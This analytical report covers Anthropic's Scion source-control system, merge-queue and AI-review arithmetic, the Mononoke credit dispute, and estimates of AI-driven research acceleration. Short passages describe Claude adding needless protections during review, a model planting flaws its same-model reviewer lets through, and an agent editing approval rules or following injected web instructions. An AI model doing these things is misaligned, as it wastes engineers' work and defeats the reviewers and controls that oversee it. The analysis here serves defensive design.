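The obvious improvement is to test many changes together. If the queue takes all 208 changes that arrived during the last test and tests them as one batch, it can keep up, provided that the batch passes. When each change has a probability p of breaking the build, independently of the others, a batch of n passes with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each change has a 1% chance of breaking the build, a batch of 208 passes about 12% of the time. The 1% is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1%, the batch passes 81% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, no more than about one change in 2,000 could break the build.

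When a batch fails, the queue has to find the change that caused the failure. The usual method is bisection, which tests half the batch to see which half contains the fault, then keeps halving that part. Finding one bad change among 208 takes up to eight rounds, or 80 minutes, during which nearly 1,700 more changes arrive. At a 1% failure rate, there are about two bad changes per batch, so the search often takes longer.

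Yegge tried testing changes in batches of ten and bisecting failed batches to find the changes that broke them. Even run one at a time, 48 builds a day could have handled 480 changes, well above the 250 his agents produced on their busiest days. But the queue still grew to 166, presumably because failed batches and bisection used up many of his builds.

A queue can also speculate by testing the first change, the first two together, the first three together and so on, all at once, on the assumption that everything will pass. Danjou points out in *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait* that OpenStack, a cloud software project, has worked this way for over a decade. When a change fails, though, the queue has to discard the tests of every change behind it, because they all included the bad change.

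This limits the queue's speed, and adding machines doesn't raise the limit. At a 1% failure rate, an average of 99 changes pass before the first failure. If each round takes ten minutes, the queue admits at most about 14,300 changes a day, less than half of Anthropic's record. The queue could also test combinations that leave out the changes most likely to fail, but that would require even more machines.

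Flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code, make all of this worse. If each test in a suite of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance of failing at random, about one in ten runs that should pass will fail. If a bisection takes eight runs and half of them should pass, it identifies the wrong change about a third of the time.

AI agents can write many such tests. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a night of trying to merge about a dozen pull requests for a social app for live-music fans, with a coding agent doing most of the work. CI failed 49 times. The agent-written tests relied on brittle test data, and pull requests failed for reasons unrelated to their changes. One developer's night is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but many tests like those would be a serious problem for a company that tests hundreds of changes together.

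Some kinds of merge queue might still work. Changes to unrelated parts of a repository could go through separate queues, so a slow test in billing wouldn't hold up research code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp, thinks merge queues become "completely untenable" if agents multiply the number of changes by 100 or 1,000. Danjou agrees about queues that process one change at a time but argues that better ones can cope, though he concedes that most companies lack Google's build machines and CI budget. Anthropic has more computing power than most, but in a monorepo the separate queues would still overlap wherever teams share code.

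### Testing after the merge

According to TechSpot, Anthropic now relies more on automated testing after changes merge and before it deploys them, meaning before it puts them into use, for example on the servers that customers use. A faulty change can therefore enter the main branch, but it won't reach customers if the tests catch it before deployment.

Claude usually fixes merge conflicts quickly, but Ana and Ben's problem is harder to spot. Scion can detect overlapping edits by comparing files, but only a test or a careful reader would catch that Ben's function is missing.

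Making this many changes a day can make it hard to find a version fit to deploy. If 1% of 30,000 daily changes break something, a new fault arrives about every five minutes. If each fault takes an hour to find and remove, the main branch contains 12 or 13 faults on average, and the chance that it has none at a given moment is about four in a million.

But a service can work even when other parts of the repository are broken. Suppose only a twentieth of the faults, or 15 a day, affect billing. If each still lasts an hour, the billing code is free of them a little over half the time. Its owners can wait to deploy until a version passes billing's own tests. This requires CI to select the tests relevant to billing, so Anthropic's rebuilt test selection service is probably as important here as Scion.

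Fixing faults quickly helps as much as introducing fewer of them. If each fault took three hours to remove, the billing code would be free of faults only about 15% of the time. If Claude could diagnose and fix each one in twenty minutes, that share would rise to about 81%.

### What it costs to find errors late

Most errors that get past the merge either arise only from a combination of changes, like Ana and Ben's, or show up only in tests too slow to run on every change. Such a test might start a whole service and send it realistic traffic for an hour.

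In the meantime, everyone else is building on the faulty code. At 30,000 merges a day, 1,250 changes merge in an hour. An agent that starts from a broken version may see a test fail and spend time fixing somebody else's mistake, perhaps while forty other agents do the same. The original change is easy to undo if nobody has touched the same code since, but if ten later changes depend on it, somebody has to undo or rewrite those too.

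Testing before deployment also gives less protection to work that never goes through deployment. A research job that uses the newest code from the main branch could run with a fault that no test has caught yet. If the job crashes, the researcher loses some time, but a fault that slightly skews the results is worse because the researcher may believe them.

Danjou worries most about losing track of which agent caused a failure. After giving up on his queue, Yegge began putting 120 to 150 commits onto the main branch at once and having a swarm of agents repair whatever broke. Danjou objects that by then, the agents that could have explained the failures have finished. He would keep testing before the merge, while each change still belongs to an agent with a goal and a plan. The queue would return each fault to the agent responsible, although he admits that no merge queue does this yet.

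The loss is probably smaller at Anthropic than in Yegge's project. Scion keeps every change as a separate changeset with its author and message, and a company can also store an agent's instructions and working notes so that a new session can continue the work. But Yegge is the only person on his codebase and can tolerate a main branch that is usually broken, whereas at Anthropic a broken main branch would interrupt hundreds of people's work.

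### Antique and its reviewers

Moving tests to after the merge makes the review before the merge more important. Anthropic's chart shows Antique replacing pull requests between late May and mid-July. The company's post is mainly about Scion, and in a passage Newman quotes, the company says it "could easily write a whole other blog post" about Antique. Slashdot describes the new review tools as AI-assisted, which could mean either that Claude only advises a human reviewer or that it can approve a change alone.

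Willison reports, from a recorded conversation about Claude Code, that the team behind it still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the "outer layers". Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude work from Slack, now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The team also releases new features to Anthropic's employees first, mainly to see which ones they keep using, but these employees will also run into some faults that the tests and reviewers missed.

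Anthropic sells a similar division of labour to its customers. Its *Claude Ship* page describes three agents that work on GitHub pull requests. One looks for bugs and ranks them by importance. Another repairs failing checks and merge conflicts, but leaves approval and merging to the customer's team. The third can approve routine changes under a policy that the customer writes as a file in the repository. In that file, the customer can set how many people must approve a change, which sensitive code always needs human approval, and whether the author counts as an approver.

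Whether an author's approval counts matters more when AI writes the code. If it does, an engineer can ask Claude for a change and approve it as its author without anyone else seeing it, whereas otherwise someone who didn't ask for the change has to look at it too. Antique's rules may be quite different, but any such system has to make this choice.

### Access rules for people and agents

The seven-person team also built what Anthropic calls a "rich source control IAM system". IAM, or identity and access management, means establishing who is making a request and deciding whether to allow it. In source control, that covers who may read a file, propose a change to it, approve the change and merge it.

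Scion's design makes fine-grained access rules easier to enforce. A full Git clone contains every file in the repository, so hiding one directory usually means moving it to another repository. Scion's clients get files from the server, which could, for example, refuse a request for model weights while allowing one for the billing code. Commits and merges also happen on the server, so it can check permissions for those too.

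Agents need narrower permissions than the people they work for. An engineer may have access to billing, payroll and the deployment scripts, but an agent correcting an error message needs only a few files in billing. If it has all of the engineer's permissions, a mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could do far more damage. An agent also shouldn't be able to edit the approval policy without a person's consent, or it could remove a rule that blocks its change. Anthropic's post names the access system but doesn't explain how it handles agents, so this paragraph describes the problems the system has to solve rather than its actual rules.

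### How much people can still read

If a careful reading takes ten minutes, reviewing 2,500 changes takes about 420 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. Reviewing 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or a full day's work for 625 people. Large changes take much longer. Webster, in *AI Works, Pull Requests Don’t*, describes huge AI-generated pull requests as a severe bottleneck for human reviewers and recommends more automated checking, including test selection.

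People can still read a small share of the changes closely. If 5% of the 30,000 changes are critical, 31 people could review them in a day. But someone, more likely Claude, has to decide which changes are critical. If that sorting misses one critical change in fifty, 30 critical changes a day merge without a person reading them.

For the rest, safety depends on how many faults get past both the AI reviewer and the tests. With N changes a day, a fraction p of them faulty, a reviewer that catches a fraction a of the faults and tests that catch a fraction t of what remains, the number that get through is

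N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − t)

If 1% of 30,000 daily changes are faulty, and the reviewer and the tests each catch 80% of the faults, 12 faults a day get through. That assumes the tests catch the same share of the faults the reviewer missed as of any others. When Claude writes the code, the tests and the review, the same misunderstanding can affect all three. If the tests catch none of the faults the reviewer misses, 60 a day get through.

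A reviewer also raises false alarms. If it wrongly objected to 5% of the good changes, it would flag 1,485 good changes a day along with 240 faulty ones, so only about one objection in seven would be right. People would soon stop reading the objections. Claude could investigate them instead, but it might add needless protections, as it did under adversarial review while building Scion.

The public evidence on how well AI reviewers perform is too weak to support these calculations. On Anthropic's product page, a director of engineering at the telecoms company TELUS says that in "numerous cases" Claude found real problems before a human reviewer arrived. This customer endorsement doesn't include how many problems Claude missed or how many false alarms it raised. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the service may "miss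 bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Anthropic advises customers to start the approval agent in an observe mode, where it posts decisions but approves nothing, and to let it approve changes once its decisions match their reviewers'. This is sensible, but agreement is a weak test for rare faults. If reviewers would catch a serious flaw in one change in 200 and approve the rest, an agent that approved everything would still match them 99.5% of the time. A better test is to plant known faults in realistic changes and count how many the agent finds. It would also help to know what share of merged changes a company later has to undo, and whether that share is higher for changes no person read.

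Even a very accurate reviewer would miss some problems, because no single change is wrong. Ten agents can each write a helper function that does nearly the same job, and all ten functions can pass their tests. Danjou writes that a merge queue "keeps main buildable" but doesn't "keep main good". Webster warns of lasting technical debt, meaning shortcuts and untidy code that make later work harder. Claude can clean up some of this, as it did with the 800 API fixes in April, but someone has to notice the problem and decide which of the ten versions to keep.

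Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits the damage from faults that people notice after deployment. It can fix a page that displays the wrong price, but it can't undo a password leak or restore customer records that the new code deleted.

A model that introduces a flaw on purpose is the hardest case for automated checking. It could choose a flaw that the tests don't cover, and a reviewer based on the same model might deliberately let it through or fail to notice it. Permissions and human approval of critical code are more useful here because they don't depend on the model behaving well. But they protect only the parts that people have marked as critical, so an unreviewed change in the outer layers must not be able to alter anything in those parts.

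## October 2026: the dispute over credit to Meta's Mononoke

Scion's changesets and derived data closely resemble a design that engineers at Facebook, now Meta, worked out in 2018. Anthropic didn't mention this in its post of 13 October, and one of those engineers, Rain Paharia, objected publicly.

### Scaling Mercurial at Facebook

Facebook began building its own source control in 2012 because no public system could handle a monorepo as large as its own was becoming. Meta's *Sapling* (2022), which announced the open-source release of part of the system, explains that the company had ruled out splitting the repository. The engineers started with an extension to Mercurial, a distributed version control system similar to Git and released in the same year. The extension grew into a separate system, Sapling, with its own storage formats and network protocols. By 2022 it held tens of millions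 of files and tens of millions of commits.

Facebook got much of this scale by moving work off the programmer's machine. Typesanitizer notes that by 2017, Facebook's servers were handling queries about history and rebasing changes. When a programmer clones a repository, Sapling's client downloads almost no history, then fetches commits and files as she needs them. To work out how two commits are related, it downloads only a few megabytes outlining the commit graph.

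Mononoke is the server in this system. Its engineers had to decide what it should store for each commit, and most people in the field would have recommended roughly Git's approach.

### The Bonsai changeset

They chose a different data model, which they named Bonsai. Paharia, who led that work in 2018, calls it "wildly contrarian" and remembers having to justify it to several layers of management. The senior managers discussed the data model in depth, which senior managers rarely do.

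Like Scion's changesets, Bonsai changesets list the changed files and contain no reference to a tree. A Git commit contains the identifier of its top tree, so a server has to finish the trees before the commit. In Bonsai, Paharia explains, the top tree instead contains the identifier of the changeset that introduced it. The server can therefore record the changeset first and build the tree later.

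The order matters most on the main branch, where changes have to land one after another. Suppose a server needs 100 milliseconds to build the trees for a change and 10 milliseconds for everything else. It can land about nine changes a second, or 785,000 a day, if it builds the trees first, and 100 a second if it builds them later. Anthropic's record of 30,401 merges in a day is well below either limit, but merges would reach the lower one in about six months if they kept doubling every five and a half weeks.

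Mononoke's engineers borrowed ideas too, according to Paharia, from Google's SrcFS and the write-ahead logs that databases use. Paharia believes Mononoke's method of rebasing on the server was new. Facebook was already rebasing on the server by 2017, so the new part was presumably doing it with Bonsai changesets.

### 13 to 15 October

Anthropic published its post on 13 October, explaining Scion through six design principles. According to *Anthropic Scion* (박, 2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, the post named Google's Piper and Meta's Sapling as precedents. The post credited Sapling with "hard-won lessons" but didn't mention Mononoke or Bonsai. Paharia complained the same day on Bluesky and LinkedIn.

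The post gave at least one careful reader, Newman, the impression that the design was new. Newman wrote the next day that Scion was a "clean-sheet design" that Anthropic had built from scratch.

On 14 October, Paharia published a blog post that put Anthropic's description of derived data beside Paharia's own description of derived data in Mononoke, from a 2022 job application to Oxide, a computer company. Both passages use "blame" as an example and point out that the server can put off some of the computation and that adding another index is easy. Paharia wrote that Anthropic's failure to mention Mononoke "borders on plagiarism", but assumed at this stage that the omission was careless and that the resemblance was mostly unintentional.

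The complaint reached the front page of Hacker News. Some readers replied that derived data is just another name for an index, and that crediting Sapling was enough because Mononoke is part of it.

Paharia answered on 15 October with a much angrier post. Its title used the phrase "ripping off", where the first post's title had called Scion "heavily inspired by Mononoke". Paharia now alleged that Anthropic had copied Mononoke intentionally, citing private confirmation and an overlap in staff between the two projects. The post also extended the comparison from derived data to the whole data model.

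Anthropic updated its post the same day. Paharia hadn't seen any change when writing, so the update probably appeared a little later. In a note at the top, Anthropic now says it has added detail about "the projects that pioneered many of the techniques we use in Scion". *Anthropic Scion* reports that the addition includes a footnote naming Mononoke and the Bonsai data model. Anthropic doesn't mention a complaint in the note, but the timing makes it very likely that it was responding to one.

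Paharia had written that the section on changesets should name Bonsai as their model. The footnote credits Mononoke and Bonsai by name, which the first version didn't do. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic left them out on purpose, and the company seems not to have replied publicly to that allegation.

### How similar the two systems are

| Feature | Scion | Meta's system | Who else had it |
|---|---|---|---|
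| Changesets that list the altered files | Yes | Yes, as Bonsai changesets | Few others, since most systems use Git-like trees |
| Indexes computed from changesets | Yes, as "derived data" | Yes, as "derived data" | Indexes in general are common |
| Rebasing on the server | Yes | Yes | GitHub merges pull requests on its servers |
| History queries on the server | Yes | Yes | Some systems older than Mononoke, Paharia believes |
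| A client that relies on the server | Yes | Yes | Piper, and very large monorepos generally |
| Sparse or virtualised checkouts | Yes | Yes | Piper and Microsoft's VFS for Git |
| Committing offline | No | Yes, if the company allows it | Git |

Server-side queries, dependent clients and partial checkouts are poor evidence of copying. Any company whose repository no longer fits comfortably on a laptop is likely to end up with them, and Google had all three. Paharia doesn't claim that the server-side queries originated with Mononoke.

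The changesets are much better evidence, because the problem doesn't require a design like Bonsai, and other teams facing it have chosen differently. Cursor also needed a log that many servers could share, but its engineers filled it with Git packfiles. Paharia thinks Epic Games can claim Mononoke as an inspiration for Lore, but Lore differs from it in several ways.

Derived data adds less than it seems to, even though the first complaint was about it. Once a team has chosen changesets, it needs indexes to answer ordinary questions about history, and Paharia agrees that this follows naturally. So the two resemblances shouldn't count as two separate coincidences. Derived data does add the shared name and the similar way of explaining it, but the name is common among database engineers.

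Paharia also points out that "Scion" is "Bonsai" with the syllables reversed and the B dropped, but allows that this might be a coincidence. A scion is a cutting that a gardener grafts onto another plant, so the name would suit a system grown from somebody else's, but it would also suit almost any offshoot.

Sapling and Scion also differ in where commits are made. A programmer using Sapling can commit on her own machine, and a service called Commit Cloud then uploads the commit at once so that a colleague can fetch it by its identifier. Scion makes the commit on the server. Both let anyone pick up unfinished work, but Sapling's method leaves more for the client to do. Meta reported tens of millions of branches in 2022, whereas Anthropic discourages its developers from using any except main and the release branches. According to *Anthropic Scion*, Anthropic worries that anything all the servers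 must agree on will become the next obstacle to growth.

All this makes it very likely that Scion's central design came from Mononoke, but the resemblance alone isn't enough to tell how. Engineers could have brought the design with them from Meta or read the published code, or Claude could have learned it in training and suggested it.

### The allegation of deliberate copying

Paharia's evidence about intent comes from an unnamed source. In the post, Paharia doesn't say how many people worked on both systems, what they did at Meta, or exactly what the source confirmed. This makes the allegation hard for others to check, although the overlap in staff should be fairly easy to establish from public career histories.

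If former members of Meta's source control team did help build Scion, they almost certainly knew they were reusing Bonsai, since Paharia had defended it to management and Meta ran it for years. But that doesn't mean anyone decided to hide where the design came from. They may have written a poor acknowledgement, or an editor may have cut a good one.

The credit to Sapling is the strongest evidence for an innocent explanation. "Sapling" can mean the client program or the whole system, including the server. Paharia argues, correctly, that anyone from Meta's team would know that crediting Sapling wasn't the same as crediting Mononoke. But that person would also know that Meta uses "Sapling" for the whole system. In its 2022 announcement, Meta referred to "the entire Sapling system" and described the server without calling it Mononoke. Somebody at Anthropic could have followed that usage in good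 faith.

Even so, the original credit was inadequate. "Hard-won lessons" suggests general advice about running a large repository, and readers wouldn't guess that Scion's basic unit of change had a close precedent in one of the systems named. The post also presented the design as the answer to a question Anthropic had asked itself about agents that are always online, which made the idea sound like the company's own. Anthropic didn't write that Claude had designed Scion, though Paharia thought the post gave that impression.

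Paharia ends by treating Anthropic's engineering posts as "largely bad-faith ripoffs" until shown otherwise. One case is too little evidence for that, especially since the company corrected it within two days.

### Credit for a design that anyone may copy

Paharia's complaint is that Anthropic presented other people's work as its own. Paharia says in both posts that copying Mononoke's design is fine, and neither post accuses Anthropic of breaking a licence. Meta published the code as open source, in Paharia's view partly to spread good ideas. Paharia hasn't worked on Mononoke for many years and asks readers to think of the team that still maintains it.

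Paharia also argues that AI makes credit more important. Models are trained on published code, so the designs they propose will often be somebody's existing work, and an engineer who accepts a proposal may never learn whose it is. But the engineer can easily find out by asking the same models. When Paharia asked Claude Opus 5.5 about prior art for Scion's design, it immediately pointed to Mononoke, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

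I would be a mistake to dismiss this as a matter of manners, because later projects tend to cite whichever version they read about.

By 24 October, the open-source project gitai had implemented Scion's design on top of a Git server. Its users may well think changesets were Anthropic's idea unless they learn about Bonsai.

### What Meta's work does to the five-month figure

Paharia contrasts two accounts of the project. In the first, an AI model took five months to build a new distributed system, get it working in production and deal with all the problems on the way. In the second, Meta's team spent ten years building and refining the system, and Anthropic then had its model rebuild it in five months. Paharia finds the second account much less impressive but "still quite an achievement", and is puzzled that Anthropic didn't simply give that account.

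Meta's ten years of work included more than Anthropic needed. Bonsai dates from 2018, and Meta's engineers also spent the decade on the client's commands, a virtual file system and support for tens of thousands of developers. Anthropic could learn from their work which design to choose and which problems to expect.

That knowledge is valuable because a team that invents its own data model may discover a flaw only under heavy load, when millions of changesets are already in the wrong format. Meta had run its system with tens of millions of commits, several years of growth for Anthropic at 17,000 merges a weekday. The seven engineers could therefore be fairly confident from the start that changesets would work at that scale.

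Nobody knows how much time Meta's design saved, but a rough calculation gives some idea. If Scion took 20 of the project's 35 person-months, and would have taken 60 without the design, the whole project would have needed 75 person-months, or just under 11 months for seven people. That is about twice as long as Anthropic took, but still quick for a new version control system, a review tool and a company-wide migration.

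Meta's contribution most weakens the comparison with Google. Google could imitate Perforce's commands, but it had to work out for itself how to spread such a large repository over many machines. Meta's engineers therefore account for some of the difference between Google's four years and Anthropic's five months, and Newman didn't allow for that when he attributed so much of it to the speed of AI.

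The comparison with Salesforce holds up better because Salesforce moved to finished software. The estimate of around two years without AI therefore already assumes that someone else had settled the design, and by that estimate Anthropic was still about five times as fast. Anthropic's claim that "developing and deploying" a system like Scion used to take years and many more engineers also holds up, because it concerns building and migrating rather than inventing.

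An overlap in staff would make the five months harder to repeat. Another company can read Mononoke's code more easily than it can hire people who remember what went wrong when Meta first ran it. If two or three of the seven had that experience, a team without it might take considerably longer, even with the same model.

Mononoke's code was free to use, but Anthropic may have thought that with Claude writing the code, a new system that did only what it needed would be less work. Adapting Mononoke would have meant connecting a large program, written around Meta's infrastructure, to the database and blob storage that Anthropic rents, and then maintaining all of it. Without AI, a team of seven would probably have tried that before writing its own system. The time that AI saved is then the difference between five months and however long the adaptation would have taken, which could be much less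 than four years.

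## What the growth in merged code says about the pace of AI research

Anthropic merged about twelve times as many changes on its busiest day in September as on an average day in May. Its research can't have sped up nearly that much, because researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for training runs and interpret the results, and faster coding does little to speed up any of these.

### Amdahl's law

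The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, about adding processors to a computer. If a fraction p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project used to take ten weeks, four of them spent coding, so that p is 0.4. If coding becomes 12 times faster, those four weeks shrink to a third of a week. The other six weeks don't change, so the project takes 6.3 weeks, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Coding is now only 5% of the project, so speeding it up further hardly helps, and even with instant coding the project would still take six weeks.

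The result depends much more on coding's share of the work than on how fast coding gets:

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 7 times faster | Coding 12 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.52 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.06 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.18 | 3.75 | 5.00 |

It therefore makes little difference here whether merges rose sevenfold or twelvefold, but the coding share matters a lot, and people can only guess at it. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people tell him they find reasonable.

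### More code than the same projects need

Amdahl's law applies when the work doesn't change. A company that does the same kind of projects 1.6 times as fast writes only 1.6 times as much code, but Anthropic's merges rose twelvefold from May to the record day in September. Faster work on the same projects therefore accounts for fewer than two of every twelve changes merged that day. The rest are mostly code that nobody would have written before.

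How much research has sped up depends on how useful the extra code is, and some of it may be very useful. Suppose a researcher has five ideas for improving how a model learns, and only one of them works. When each idea took four weeks to code, she had to pick one without knowing whether it would work. Now she can code all five in under two weeks. Amdahl's law doesn't include this gain, because it covers only the time saved on the one idea she would have tried anyway.

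Kwa's model allows for such gains. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input. If M is the growth in code, β is coding's original share of the time and nothing else speeds up, a researcher's output grows by

U = M^β

With eight times as much code and a coding share of 50%, the speedup is about 2.8. With twelve times as much code and a coding share of 40%, it is 2.7, compared with 1.6 from Amdahl's law.

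Kwa then tests how much the answer depends on whether code can stand in for other research work. If code mostly can't replace that work, researchers must be coding 23 times faster but spending only 17% of their time coding. If it mostly can, they are coding about four times faster and doing little else. Their output rises by a factor of 2.75 to 3.1 in either case.

Eight happens to be close to e², or about 7.4, and the answer barely moves when M is near that value because two effects cancel. At 45, the multiple that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, they no longer cancel, and the same equations give a gain anywhere from about 4 to 12, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. By the autumn, then, even a perfect count of code would have been little help in estimating research output.

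The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write extra code because it's fun, or because their managers can see it, the true gain is smaller. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, after allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### Computing power and judgement

The researcher with five ideas also needs enough processors to test them all. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is roughly

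(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, research overall goes only about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research through productivity alone. But computing power is growing too, tripling every year according to Kwa, and that by itself would multiply the inputs to research by about 1.6.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the processing power that reinforcement learning runs used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, making up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for processors, as one would expect if computing power was already limiting them.

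People also still make most of the decisions. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by the kind of research work it served, and high-level planning made up very little of it. The company expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. An agent can run five experiments overnight, but if two of them seem to work, someone has to decide whether the improvement is real and would also appear in a much larger model.

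### METR's estimate

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but didn't pay it.

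The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Taking other evidence into account, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR is unsure how far it carries over to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that qualification and reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as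 a year ago.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

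METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence for AI's share.

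METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" there. So the acceleration so far seems to come from AI helping researchers, and full automation could add to it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The bottleneck details are a particular loss because they would help show how much more progress faster coding can bring to research.

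METR says that much of the evidence it wasn't allowed to publish had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. So it wouldn't be fair to treat that evidence as stronger proof than what METR published.

### Comparing the code with the estimate

Kwa's formula and Greenblatt's rule can turn code per person into a rough prediction of research speed, which can be checked against METR's estimate. The table uses a coding share of 50% and leaves out growth in computing power.

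| Quarter | Code per person, as a multiple of the old level | Researcher output | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The average over the four quarters is 1.9, the same as METR's figure for the index. Some of that agreement is luck, because the multiple of 45 may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Research also takes months to show up in a finished model, so the summer's code can hardly have affected scores by October. Without the third quarter, the average is about 1.6, which is still within METR's range.

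Even so, the comparison shows that a large rise in code is compatible with a much smaller rise in research speed. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, code per person rose 18-fold, while predicted research speed slightly more than doubled.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and the company's statements about it changed a lot during 2026. In April, Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI, in a passage that Kwa quotes. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

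METR thinks the public version of that report understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that METR also saw a private version, and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

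METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February report and found its staff survey too small and crude to support the conclusions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the models improve.

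On 10 November, Anthropic said in the second amendment to its filing to sell shares that it had met the threshold. The company gave its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models as the reasons, and said that its observations of current models were not the basis. Eight days earlier, it had said only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. This is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, as the policy notes and Greenblatt's rule illustrates. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration. (A company can also meet the threshold with a single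 model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to this.)

Including expectations seems sensible. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no measurement available in November could have shown whether Anthropic was above or below 2. Measurements also lag, since a benchmark score reflects research done months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

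Outsiders can't assess the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had asked METR to withhold the forecasts METR saw. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't one of the investigators, thinks from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If she is right, the determination is less speculative than Anthropic's wording suggests.

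### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the 18 November post subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that people give them. These figures are better evidence about research than a count of merges, because a failed task doesn't count as finished.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models and serving them to users.

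Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what such rates are worth. If agents complete a share q of the tasks and people do the rest at their old speed, the work goes

1 / (1 − q)

times as fast. For two-to-four-hour tasks, that is 1.3 times in March and 1.9 times in October. For monitoring it is 4.8, and for serving code 1.3. A researcher who used to split her time equally between monitoring and serving code would go 2.1 times as fast overall, because she would now spend nearly 80% of her time on serving code.

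This leaves out the time people spend explaining tasks and checking results, as well as the many tasks that agents finish with some help. In its September post, OpenAI said people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. The change could have lowered the success rate, if researchers came to trust agents with harder tasks, or raised it, if they learned which tasks to avoid.

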